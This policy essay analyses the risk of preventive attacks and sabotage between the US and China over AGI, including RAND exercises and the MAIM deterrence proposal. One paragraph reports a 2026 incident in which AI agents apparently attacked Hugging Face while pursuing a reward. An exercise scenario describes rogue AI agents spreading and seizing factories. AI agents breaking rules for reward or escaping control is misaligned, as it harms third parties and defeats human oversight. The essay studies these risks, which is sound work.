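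A delay could be worth much more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Robert Johnson did not think a delay of four or five years was worth a war with China, and he was probably right. In AI, a country that gained four years on a rival could move from far behind to well ahead. An attacker would therefore accept larger risks for a four-year delay, if an attack could cause one.

Governments would also have much less time to think. Kennedy was pressing for action by January 1963, and President Johnson settled the matter in September 1964. In those twenty months officials sounded out Moscow, learned how difficult a raid would be and worked out what a Chinese bomb would mean. If B believed it had only six months, its leaders might have to decide before anyone had done that work. Haste would also hamper the attack. The Joint Chiefs needed more than four months to plan the bombing of China's nuclear sites,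 which were at fixed locations.

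## How likely an attack over AGI is

Analysts who agree that AGI could upset the balance of power still disagree about how likely anyone is to attack to prevent it. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme and Burdette and Demelash, who wrote for RAND, at the low one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think no great power would stay passive while a rival sought dominance in AI. Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

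Both could be right, because a state can respond without going to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly expect sabotage, which is much easier to imagine than a missile attack on a nuclear power. Critics sometimes conflate the two. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, for example, treats their proposal as a matter of "threats of preventive war". The remaining dispute is over how frightened a government would have to be before it used force openly.

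### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask what would follow politically. So their low estimate does not come from doubting the technology. They name four variables that affect the pressure to attack, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the later RAND version of their paper. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Import AI is his newsletter.) The variables match the quantities in the inequality given earlier:

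| Variable | Quantity in the inequality | Belief that makes an attack more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the expected power shift | *d* and *L* | AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the first state to have it will keep them |
| Effectiveness of preventive action | *s* | Force can stop the rival's project |
| Cost of preventive action | *C* | The rival will not escalate to general war |
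| Inevitability of conflict | *u* | The rival will attack, or make extreme demands, once it is stronger |

The fourth variable affects how much B expects to lose by attacking, as well as how much it fears waiting. Suppose a war would inflict losses of 10 on B, and B sees a 60 percent chance of having to fight it later anyway, perhaps over Taiwan. Attacking now then adds only 4 to B's expected losses. A government that has given up on peace will therefore expect a preventive attack to add much less to its losses than a government that thinks the quarrel can go on for decades without fighting.

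According to Burdette and Demelash, leaders might start a preventive war if they believe three things at once: that AGI will shift power decisively and permanently, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force can prevent it without starting a general war that would destroy them just as surely. If a leader had a 30 percent chance of holding each belief, and the three were independent, the chance of holding all of them would be under 3 percent. But they are probably not independent, because a leader who expects annihilation will look hard for reasons to think an attack would work. If the first belief still had a 30 percent chance, but each belief made the next one 50 percent likely, the chance of holding all three would rise to 7.5 percent.

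Missile strikes are the hardest kind of attack to believe would stay limited, and cyberattacks are the easiest. The paper's low estimate of the likelihood of war is therefore convincing, but it is much less reassuring about sabotage.

Clark concludes from the analysis that persuading governments that AGI will transform the world makes them more likely to attack over it. He also expects a slow spread of AI through the economy and the armed forces to lower the risk, which agrees with the bargaining model.

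Keeping governments uninformed about AGI would be a poor answer to Clark's dilemma, even if it were possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may also lead states to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes control. A government that had ignored the subject might also have to face it for the first time during a crisis, with a few weeks to decide and nobody involved who had thought about it before.

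Some leaders already talk as if winning the AI race would decide everything. Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is close to the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage that Burdette and Demelash find dangerous, but it is one belief of several, and politicians also use such slogans to sell investment and deregulation. A Chinese official reading the slogan has less reason to discount it.

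### War and attack

Burdette and Demelash released a working paper in May 2025, and RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, had appeared by early October. The abstracts are nearly the same, but the later one importantly replaces "preventive war" with "preventive attacks" as the thing that is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one.

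Both versions use three scenarios of how the pressure could lead to military action, and both call the probability of *war* low. In the later version, then, the absolute estimate covers war, while the comparison covers a wider class of events. If a state bombed one data centre, the other side bombed a port in reply, and both then stopped, most people would call that an attack, but many would hesitate to call it a war. The headline finding does not rule out a substantial chance of such an exchange.

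Another RAND paper, listed by one library as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence"), sorts the ways a state might undermine an opponent's AI development and compares them with past power shifts and nuclear programmes. According to the paper, not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

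These two effects counteract each other only if the choice is between war and doing nothing. A government that is alarmed but unsure would most naturally choose a small action that it could deny or stop. Uncertainty therefore makes open war less likely and sabotage more likely.

### Before and after the first AGI

CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. Most writing on preventive war concerns the cusp, when the state that is behind might attack the leader before the race ends. Burdette and Demelash's comparison suggests that the next phase, a monopoly in which one state has AGI and wants to keep the other from getting it, is more dangerous.

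The four variables help to explain why. Before anyone has AGI, B has to guess what it will do. Once A has it, A knows, and can also use it to find and disable B's projects. As an illustration, suppose that when A is on the cusp of AGI, B sees a 0.3 chance that AGI would bring dominance, a 0.4 chance that A would abuse it, and a 0.3 chance that an attack would work. The product is 0.036, so B attacks only if subordination looks about 28 times as bad as the consequences of attacking. After A succeeds, suppose it puts the same three chances for B's project at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The product is 0.19, so A attacks if subordination looks a little over five times as bad as the consequences of attacking.

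This comparison assumes that both sides fear an equally large loss. But A's usual alternative to attacking is parity, since B would only be catching up, whereas B's alternative when A is on the cusp of AGI is subordination. If losing its monopoly seemed a fifth as bad to A as subordination seemed to B, A would attack only if the loss, measured on B's scale, were 26 times the harm from war, and the two states would be about equally likely to attack. So the finding depends on whether leaders with a monopoly would regard losing it as a disaster. Truman and his advisers decided that they could live with losing the American nuclear monopoly. But nuclear weapons do not improve themselves, and an American president who believed that a Chinese AGI would soon be designing better AGIs might find the loss harder to accept.

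A monopolist might also have less need to attack. If AGI gave A overwhelming power, A could demand that B close its laboratories and expect B to comply. B's progress would matter less if AGI gave A only modest advantages. A would be most tempted to attack if AGI were powerful enough to make a monopoly worth defending but too weak for threats alone to protect it.

If the finding is right, war would remain a danger after the race is won, and the winner would be more likely than the loser to start it. The loser can foresee this, and its fear of a later attack on its own laboratories gives it another reason to attack while the leader is close to AGI but does not yet have it.

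Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less worthwhile. If AGI requires enormous computing sites, they suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single site is critical. An attack would then be less likely to succeed and would take more resources. However, the work would take years and be visible to a rival, which might decide it had to strike before the sites were protected. Spreading out new sites from the beginning avoids most of this problem, because they are never as vulnerable as concentrated sites would have been.

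### What officials did in exercises

RAND has tested reactions to AGI in a series of two-hour exercises called Day After AGI. Participants play senior US National Security Council officials, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group recommends a course of action to the president. Each exercise has two turns, and the situation changes in the second, usually for the worse.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for direct support because its own system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

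Participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage advocated a more aggressive response, and gave more weight to options that might help American AI but could make a crisis with China more likely. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety would give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

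This pattern is consistent with Burdette and Demelash, but it doesn't show that the belief caused the aggression. People who already favour a hard line on China may find a first-mover advantage easier to believe in. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that the advantage would last three months and the other half ten years. "Aggressive" also covers a wide range of policies. Participants often called for more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give laboratories access to classified data. RAND's main findings do not include a recommendation to strike China.

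More worryingly, carrying out the aggressive options would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which in 1963 and 1964 gave American officials time to work out that attacking China's nuclear programme was a bad idea. A belief that the first state to get AGI wins everything makes an attack look more attractive and also removes from the decision the people who would argue against it.

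In the second scenario, Robot Insurgency, participants did not know who had attacked them. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The first group had two officials and twelve analysts, while the last consisted entirely of officials.

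The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

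Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

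Exercises like these can show which questions officials disagree on and what information they ask for. Smith and colleagues designed theirs to find gaps in American preparations and do not claim to predict behaviour. They also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Even if all ten runs of the two scenarios had ended without an attack, that would be consistent with a chance of attack as high as one in four per run. Players also lose nothing by ordering a strike, and they don't have to answer to voters if they refuse and their country loses the race.

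A larger gap is that every participant advised an American president. Nobody played a Chinese leader watching American laboratories approach AGI, so the exercises provide no direct evidence of whether Beijing would attack. In the exercises MIRI describes, teams played both countries, and mutual sabotage was common.

### Attacking the wrong enemy

In Robot Insurgency, a group that blamed China in the first turn would have prepared to fight a country that had done nothing and whose help it would need a week later. War could start this way without anyone deciding to prevent a rival's AGI, because a government could weigh the consequences of war sensibly and still blame the wrong country.

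Retaliation is worth the risk only if the probability that the suspected state is guilty exceeds *X* / (*X* + *Y*), where *X* is the harm of retaliating against an innocent state and *Y* is the harm of failing to respond to a guilty one. If *X* is nine times *Y*, the threshold is 90 percent. If officials expect more attacks within days, failing to respond looks worse. If they think it three times as bad as before, the threshold falls to 75 percent. This is the effect the participants described, and it lowers the standard of proof just when the evidence is newest and least reliable.

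Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it described in a technical report the following month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The delay also matters for attribution. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide what to do during a week when the company responsible did not know its agents were involved, and Washington could have sincerely denied any part in the attack.

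Sabotage adds to the risk of war. Once two states are known to interfere with each other's AI projects, each will suspect the other whenever a training run fails or a cooling system breaks. A third country or a criminal group could stage an attack and make it look like the work of one of them, and AI makes such deception easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and co-authors, also warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised it. It would then overestimate its chances and refuse a deal that it should have accepted.

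Participants in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. In May 2026 Trump and Xi told their officials to establish a channel for AI talks, according to CNAS, and in September Washington announced one for AI incidents, Axios reported. A channel would help only if each side believed the other. Both a guilty state and an innocent one would deny an attack, so a denial alone would be weak evidence. Logs and samples of the attacking code would be stronger evidence, though a government might hesitate to share them if they exposed its own vulnerabilities.

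### An American plan to attack

One of the CNAS report's nine recommendations is that the United States test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. Others include diplomatic channels with China on AI and a better system for tracking progress towards AGI. The report predicts constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and recommends that policymakers manage this tension without trying to resolve it.

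Jacob Stokes, the lead author, went further than the recommendation, writing that in some circumstances Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has developed one. Government agencies would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of the strikes leading to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, also warned about the consequences of such strikes. In China, Global Times responded with the commentary on "preemptive" strikes mentioned earlier.

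A think tank's recommendation is not government policy, and a government can plan for an option without choosing it. But Chinese planners cannot easily tell how seriously Washington takes the idea. A prudent planner would assume that someone in the Pentagon was preparing a list of Chinese targets, and would ask for a list of American targets in response.

The kind of exercise CNAS proposes could still be useful if it corrected the weaknesses of RAND's. Its designers could have a separate team play China, with its own nuclear forces and its own doubts about American intentions. They could also leave the players unsure whether China was close to AGI, since a government that knew would face a much easier decision. If such an exercise mostly ended in escalation, Washington would have a strong reason to drop the option.

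An American strike is easier to imagine than a Chinese one, for practical as well as historical reasons. The United States could hit targets in China with conventionally armed bombers and cruise missiles, while China would probably have to use an intercontinental missile to hit the United States.

### Sabotage, limited strikes and general war

Sabotage is likely if one state seems close to a dangerous lead. A limited strike on a nuclear-armed great power is unlikely and would be unprecedented, and a deliberate general war over AGI is even less likely.

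General war could nevertheless come from the milder actions. Suppose there is an even chance of a sabotage campaign, and that a campaign takes eight attacks, the number B needed to make up a two-year lag in the earlier example. If each attack has a 2 percent chance of leading to general war, the whole campaign has a 15 percent chance, and the risk from sabotage is about 7.5 percent. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of a limited strike, which would have a 20 percent chance of leading to general war. The risk from strikes is then 1 percent. A limited strike is ten times as likely to lead to general war as a single act of sabotage, but sabotage contributes most of the risk because it is much more likely to happen and states repeat it.

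The 2 percent is a guess and may be far too high, since the United States and China have broken into each other's networks for years without armed conflict. At 0.2 percent per attack, a campaign of eight would carry a risk of about 1.6 percent, and sabotage and strikes would contribute about equally. But those intrusions were mostly thefts of information, and nobody has much experience with attacks meant to cripple a project the victim considers decisive for its future.

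War could also start over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from the island, and argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate to war. A fight over Taiwan's status could also cut the leading state off from the chips it needs, so a government that feared losing the race might be less willing to back down. The officials in Robot Insurgency turned to the Taiwan Strait as soon as they suspected China, though the scenario was about robots and power stations.

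## Deterrence by threat of sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 as a way to keep the peace through the threat of sabotage. It is one of three parts of their strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, especially to terrorists, and staying competitive with rival states.

### The argument

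Suppose state A is considering building superintelligence. If A keeps control of it, A may gain weapons that overcome state B's nuclear deterrent. If A loses control of it, the system may endanger everyone, including B. B's survival is at risk in both cases, so B will threaten to sabotage the project. A then expects the project to fail and doesn't start it. The same threat from A deters B from starting its own project.

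The possibility of losing control gives more states a reason to object. An American ally might not fear American domination, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it would still have good reason to worry about a project that could escape control.

The proposal's defenders use "a bid for superintelligence" mainly to mean an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research. They regard this as the most plausible path to dominance and note that most leading AI companies plan to try it. A recursion makes both dangers worse, since A's lead could widen quickly with little human oversight.

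Others had suggested attacking data centres before MAIM. MIRI cites a 2023 Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Attacks in his plan would enforce an agreement, while MAIM can start without one because each state makes the threat on its own behalf. Hendrycks and Khoja say that only the more stable versions of MAIM need verification and enforcement.

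### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that great powers will respond to a bid for superintelligence with sabotage, and they recommend that governments accept this condition and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the forecast and the recommendation. A government could believe the forecast without following the advice. For example, if Washington expected China to sabotage American projects, it might conceal them, protect them better and threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider that strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear understandings between the two sides.

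A comment under their article in defence of MAIM separates the claims more clearly. The first is that leading AI projects need so many chips in one place that a rival state can watch and cripple them. The second is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if new methods let developers use fewer chips or guard them better. The forecast might therefore come true for a few years and then fail, unless governments deliberately keep their own projects easy to attack, which few defence ministries would like.

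So far there is little evidence for the MAIM forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need no excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military cyber units need none to prepare attacks on its data centres. This is plausible, but preparations kept secret don't deter anyone. In April 2025 MIRI asked why the United States and China were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's projects, beyond American limits on chip exports. One possible answer is that no project yet looks dangerous enough. If so, the forecast is hard to test until a project comes close to superintelligence, because the evidence before then would look the same whether or not states would eventually act.

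### Measures to keep the balance

The plan centres on an escalation ladder. Each state would tell its rivals how it would respond to particular steps, with responses ranging from covert interference with a training run, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, to hostilities that go beyond AI. MIRI gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The target gets a chance to back down at each stage, and the attacker can find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

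Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and might be easier to keep limited. But building them there also makes an attack more tempting. If it halved the chance that a strike leads to general war, from 20 to 10 percent, but made a strike three times as likely, the overall risk of war from strikes would rise by half. Nuclear strategists call a similar problem the stability-instability paradox. When both sides feel sure that a nuclear war won't happen, they may feel freer to fight smaller wars.

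Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checks on the location of advanced chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, so that states can see each other's projects more clearly. They also want states to discuss which activities would bring a response, tie sabotage to concrete national security interests, and avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want to make the AI industry more resilient.

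The request not to harden projects conflicts with the goal of keeping dangerous AI from spreading. A laboratory that a rival's spies can enter is probably also open to others. Barnett and Scher warn that the theft of model weights would greatly increase the risk of proliferation, but they also ask whether tight security might do harm by keeping other governments from seeing what a project is doing. One comment defending MAIM suggests that stealing weights is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. That might suit B, but the next thief could be a criminal group. A government could guard its weights closely and still let inspectors count its chips, which would serve both aims better than leaving everything exposed, though B would then find it harder to sabotage the project quietly.

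### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with MAD, but the two threats work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether the victim can retaliate | Yes, and this is what deters the attack | Yes, and this makes the threat of sabotage less believable |
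| How clear the trigger is | Very clear: missiles in flight | Unclear: a judgement about a laboratory's work |
| Whether the victim knows who did it | Usually | Often not, if the sabotage is covert |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a clear view of the act, clear attribution, and a shared understanding of how the threat works. They are unsure about the other three, including whether a response would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by how well it matches MAD, since MAD has lasted without fully meeting its own assumptions.

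MAIM differs from MAD in one important way. Under MAD, a state loses nothing by waiting, because its second-strike forces will still work tomorrow. Under MAIM, B's threat loses its force once A's project succeeds, so B has to act on a forecast of what A's system will be able to do. MAIM is therefore a policy of threatening preventive attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly speaking, the strikes on Iran were preventive rather than preemptive. They are also a discouraging example, because the threat of attack did not deter Iran. It had known for years that Israel or the United States might bomb its nuclear sites, and it kept enriching uranium until they did.

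MAD also differs from MAIM in that it only requires each side not to start a nuclear attack. American companies are already trying to automate AI research, so a Chinese threat would have to make them stop. Strategists usually call this compellence and consider it harder than deterrence, partly because the target has to back down in public.

### A game of build or refrain

Whether the threat of sabotage works depends on how often sabotage would succeed and how much the target would lose. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to build superintelligence, and each will sabotage the other if the other builds. Sabotage stops a project for good with probability *s*. Let *W* be a state's gain if its own project succeeds first, *L* its loss if its rival's does, and *K* its loss when its rival sabotages it, including the wasted investment. If both refrain, both get 0.

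If B refrains, building is worth (1 − *s*) × *W* − *s* × *K* to A. A does better by refraining when

*s* > *W* / (*W* + *K*).

If B builds and A refrains, B's project survives A's sabotage with probability 1 − *s*, so A expects to lose (1 − *s*) × *L*. If A builds too, and each has an even chance of finishing first when both projects survive, each state wins with probability (1 − *s*²)/2. Building is then worth (1 − *s*²) × (*W* − *L*)/2 − *s* × *K* to A. The table gives the sabotage success rate above which A refrains when *W* is 10 and *L* is 30, values that assume leaders fear subordination more than they want dominance.

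| Loss from sabotage (*K*) | A refrains if B refrains | A refrains even if B builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 91% | above 92% |
| 3 | above 77% | above 80% |
| 10 | above 50% | above 59% |
| 30 | above 25% | above 35% |

If A loses little more than some wasted work when it is sabotaged, sabotage has to succeed more than nine times in ten to deter A. Covert sabotage, which mostly delays projects by days or months, probably falls far short of that rate. A can also try again. Suppose A gains 10 if an attempt gets through and loses 1 if sabotage stops it, which happens 90 percent of the time. An attempt is still just worth making, since 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 is 0.1, and the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 41 percent.

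For values between the two columns, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If sabotage lowers A's payoff by 10 and works 55 percent of the time, A refrains if it expects B to refrain and builds if it expects B to build. Inspections would help most in this range, because each state would refrain if it were sure the other was refraining too.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that MAIM doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone), or at least not the peaceful kind that MAD does. It argues that aggressive building beats restraint because the prize for reaching superintelligence might be unlimited. The table shows that this depends on the numbers. As *W* grows, the success rate needed to deter A approaches 100 percent, and with an infinite prize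 only certain failure would deter. But an infinite prize would also justify starting a nuclear war to win it, which suggests the assumption is unreasonable. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might hold back even when such a calculation favoured building, because they would hate to lose a huge investment or start a war.

A's fear of losing control makes it easier to deter. If A thinks its superintelligence has a one in ten chance of escaping control, at a loss of 50 to A, building without interference is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If B refrains from building, sabotage that causes A a loss of 10 then has to work only 29 percent of the time to deter A, instead of 50 percent. If A puts the chance of escape at one in six, building is worth nothing even if nobody interferes. Convincing a rival that its project could escape control might therefore deter it better than sabotage, without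 provoking anyone.

### Where to draw the line

MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence, drawing on Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. Three concern the red line. A state should be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and rivals should be able to see when it crosses and to say clearly in advance where the line is. The other four are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the threat outweighs what the target would gain, and that the target's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

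Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a red line could be, leaving little time between crossing it and a decisive advantage. Progress toward it is also gradual. A company might let AI do a third of its research one year and half the next, and keep a few people approving designs so that it could always deny that its research was fully automated. Strategists call this salami slicing, a series of steps that each seem too small to fight over.

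MIRI also argues that the reasoning is circular. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to respond to a crossed line unless it can tell that the line has been crossed, and it may need inspections to do that. MIRI thinks the only solution might be to make threats unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. The circularity is less of a problem for China, whose spies may already see enough of what American laboratories are doing.

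Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a useful red line, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors would plainly warrant a response. They add that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still influence what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague, but they expect talks to clarify the lines over time. If talks fail, the target would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

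The examples are less reassuring than they look. A laboratory that gradually automates its research may not know that it has crossed anybody's line, whereas a government that attacks a power grid knows what it is doing, and everyone notices the blackout. Vague laws work partly because a court settles disputes, but under MAIM the offended state would be both judge and enforcer, relying on secret evidence. Uncertainty about the line might make a cautious state keep its distance, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but it might also lead a frightened rival to decide that the state crossed it months ago.

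MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could watch for both and would have more time to respond. But the earlier line would also delay many harmless and useful kinds of AI. MIRI is more willing than most to accept that delay because it wants to halt frontier AI anyway. Washington seems unlikely to accept a line that American companies have already crossed.

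Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that any threshold exists. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one state a chance at absolute dominance. If he is right, there is nothing definite for MAIM to forbid. But rivals would also have much less reason to attack during a gradual, uneven shift, so there would be less need for MAIM.

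### Striking early and hiding

Because the trigger for sabotage is unclear and the threat works only for a limited time, B has a reason to act while the evidence is still poor. Better evidence may come too late. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published eight days after the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

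The threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to develop AI quickly and in secret. Mazarr notes that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. Barnett and Scher call for research on how quickly a state could build a secret AI data centre. If a state could build one before its rivals found it, neither sabotage nor an agreement would be reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself and expect the ladder and the inspections to reduce them. They also argue that cheap sabotage may help prevent war, because a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

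*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening and concealing projects among the ways to avert an attack, because attackers are less likely to try if they expect to fail. They differ on what B would do if it could no longer sabotage A quietly. B might give up, or it might use missiles. Giving up seems much more likely when both states have nuclear weapons, since a missile strike could be as bad for B as the subordination it feared, but an attack would also be far more dangerous.

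Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the escalation ladder and the inspections could make any race less dangerous. But openly threatening sabotage also gives rivals a new reason to hide their work, even if they aren't seeking dominance.

They go further and suggest that a state which hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate would give others "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Refusing to negotiate is worrying, but hardening alone is weak evidence. Suppose one state in ten is making a bid for dominance, all of those states harden their projects, and half of the others also do so because they fear theft and sabotage. Then only about 18 percent of the states that harden their projects are making a bid for dominance.

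### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker could strike fewer targets, but would probably gain only a few months. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target country can deter sabotage. The United States might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than attack.

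The game above assumed that B would carry out its threat. Sabotage that works saves B a loss of 30, so attempting it is worth 30 × *s* to B. Suppose that A retaliates with equal damage. If the sabotage does 10 of damage to A, B gains on average when it works more than a third of the time, so the threat is believable in the range where it would also deter A. If it does 30 of damage, B never gains, because B would lose 30 for certain and might still suffer the loss it was trying to avoid. The threats that would deter A even if the sabotage seldom worked are therefore the ones B would be least willing to carry out.

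MIRI describes the same problem using two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment persuades it that it will be worse off even if it succeeds. Denial is usually more stable. But sabotage probably cannot make an AI project fail, so MIRI expects states to turn to punishment, including attacks on non-AI targets, which carries a much higher risk of war.

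Rehman and his co-authors offer a simpler reason for doubt. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well defy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would learn from repeated sabotage how strongly others objected. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might steer it towards safer ones, and the cost of hardening its project might slow it down. These are real benefits, but they mostly come from slowing a rival and influencing its methods, which achieves less than persuading every state not to try. They also say that, in practice, a state which expected such a robust response would not bid for dominance at all costs, but this is the point in dispute, and they offer no new evidence for it.

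Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that officials who understand superintelligence will come to accept sabotage as self-defence. The RAND commentary called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe a bid for total dominance.

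Attitudes could change in that way, but a norm that let China sabotage American laboratories would also let the United States sabotage Chinese ones. Such a norm would make the threat of sabotage more believable and sabotage itself more common. Governments would also have to become much more afraid of AGI before they accepted it, and that fear would make open war more likely.

### From sabotage to war

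An escalation ladder works only if both sides rank its steps in the same order. B might mean a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply as a mild warning, and A might treat it as an attack on critical infrastructure. States could settle some of these differences in advance, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that discussing the ladder would be better than discovering the disagreements in a crisis.

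Secrecy causes another problem. Critics object that a state often cannot tell who sabotaged it, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing, because the risk of failure deters a state no matter who the saboteur is. That is true, but they also want early sabotage to serve as a message, and A will miss the message if it mistakes the damage for an accident or blames a criminal group. To warn A, B has to let the sabotage be traced, which invites retaliation.

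The state under attack also has to decide whether to give way. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the case for MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each, given the earlier ones. It puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting that an American superintelligence would strip it of its power, 60 percent on China then setting American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and 60 percent on Washington yielding instead of risking a world war. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are judgements, and they concern a weaker claim than the original one, because a state could lose six months and still reach superintelligence first.

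The same figures imply that the other 75 percent of cases fall into three groups. In 30 percent, China never becomes alarmed enough. In 28 percent, it is alarmed but doesn't cause a delay that long. In 17 percent, it does serious damage but Washington refuses to yield. Successful sabotage therefore makes Washington back down in about three of every five cases. In the other two, China must either escalate or accept that its threat has failed.

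## Ways to reassure a rival instead of threatening it

Under MAIM, B tries to hold A back by threatening its project. Even if the threat works, B still fears A's success as much as before. Other proposals aim to reduce that fear. In the inequality given earlier, a promise that B believes lowers *u*, the chance that A would use its dominance, and better protection lowers *L*, what B would lose if A did. An agreement that stops both states' projects lowers *d*, the chance that A gets the means to dominate.

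### Promises with a price

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, argues that an American promise not to trample other states would serve the United States as well as China. A preventive war would probably do the United States severe damage even if it won, and at times during the Cold War Washington built its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

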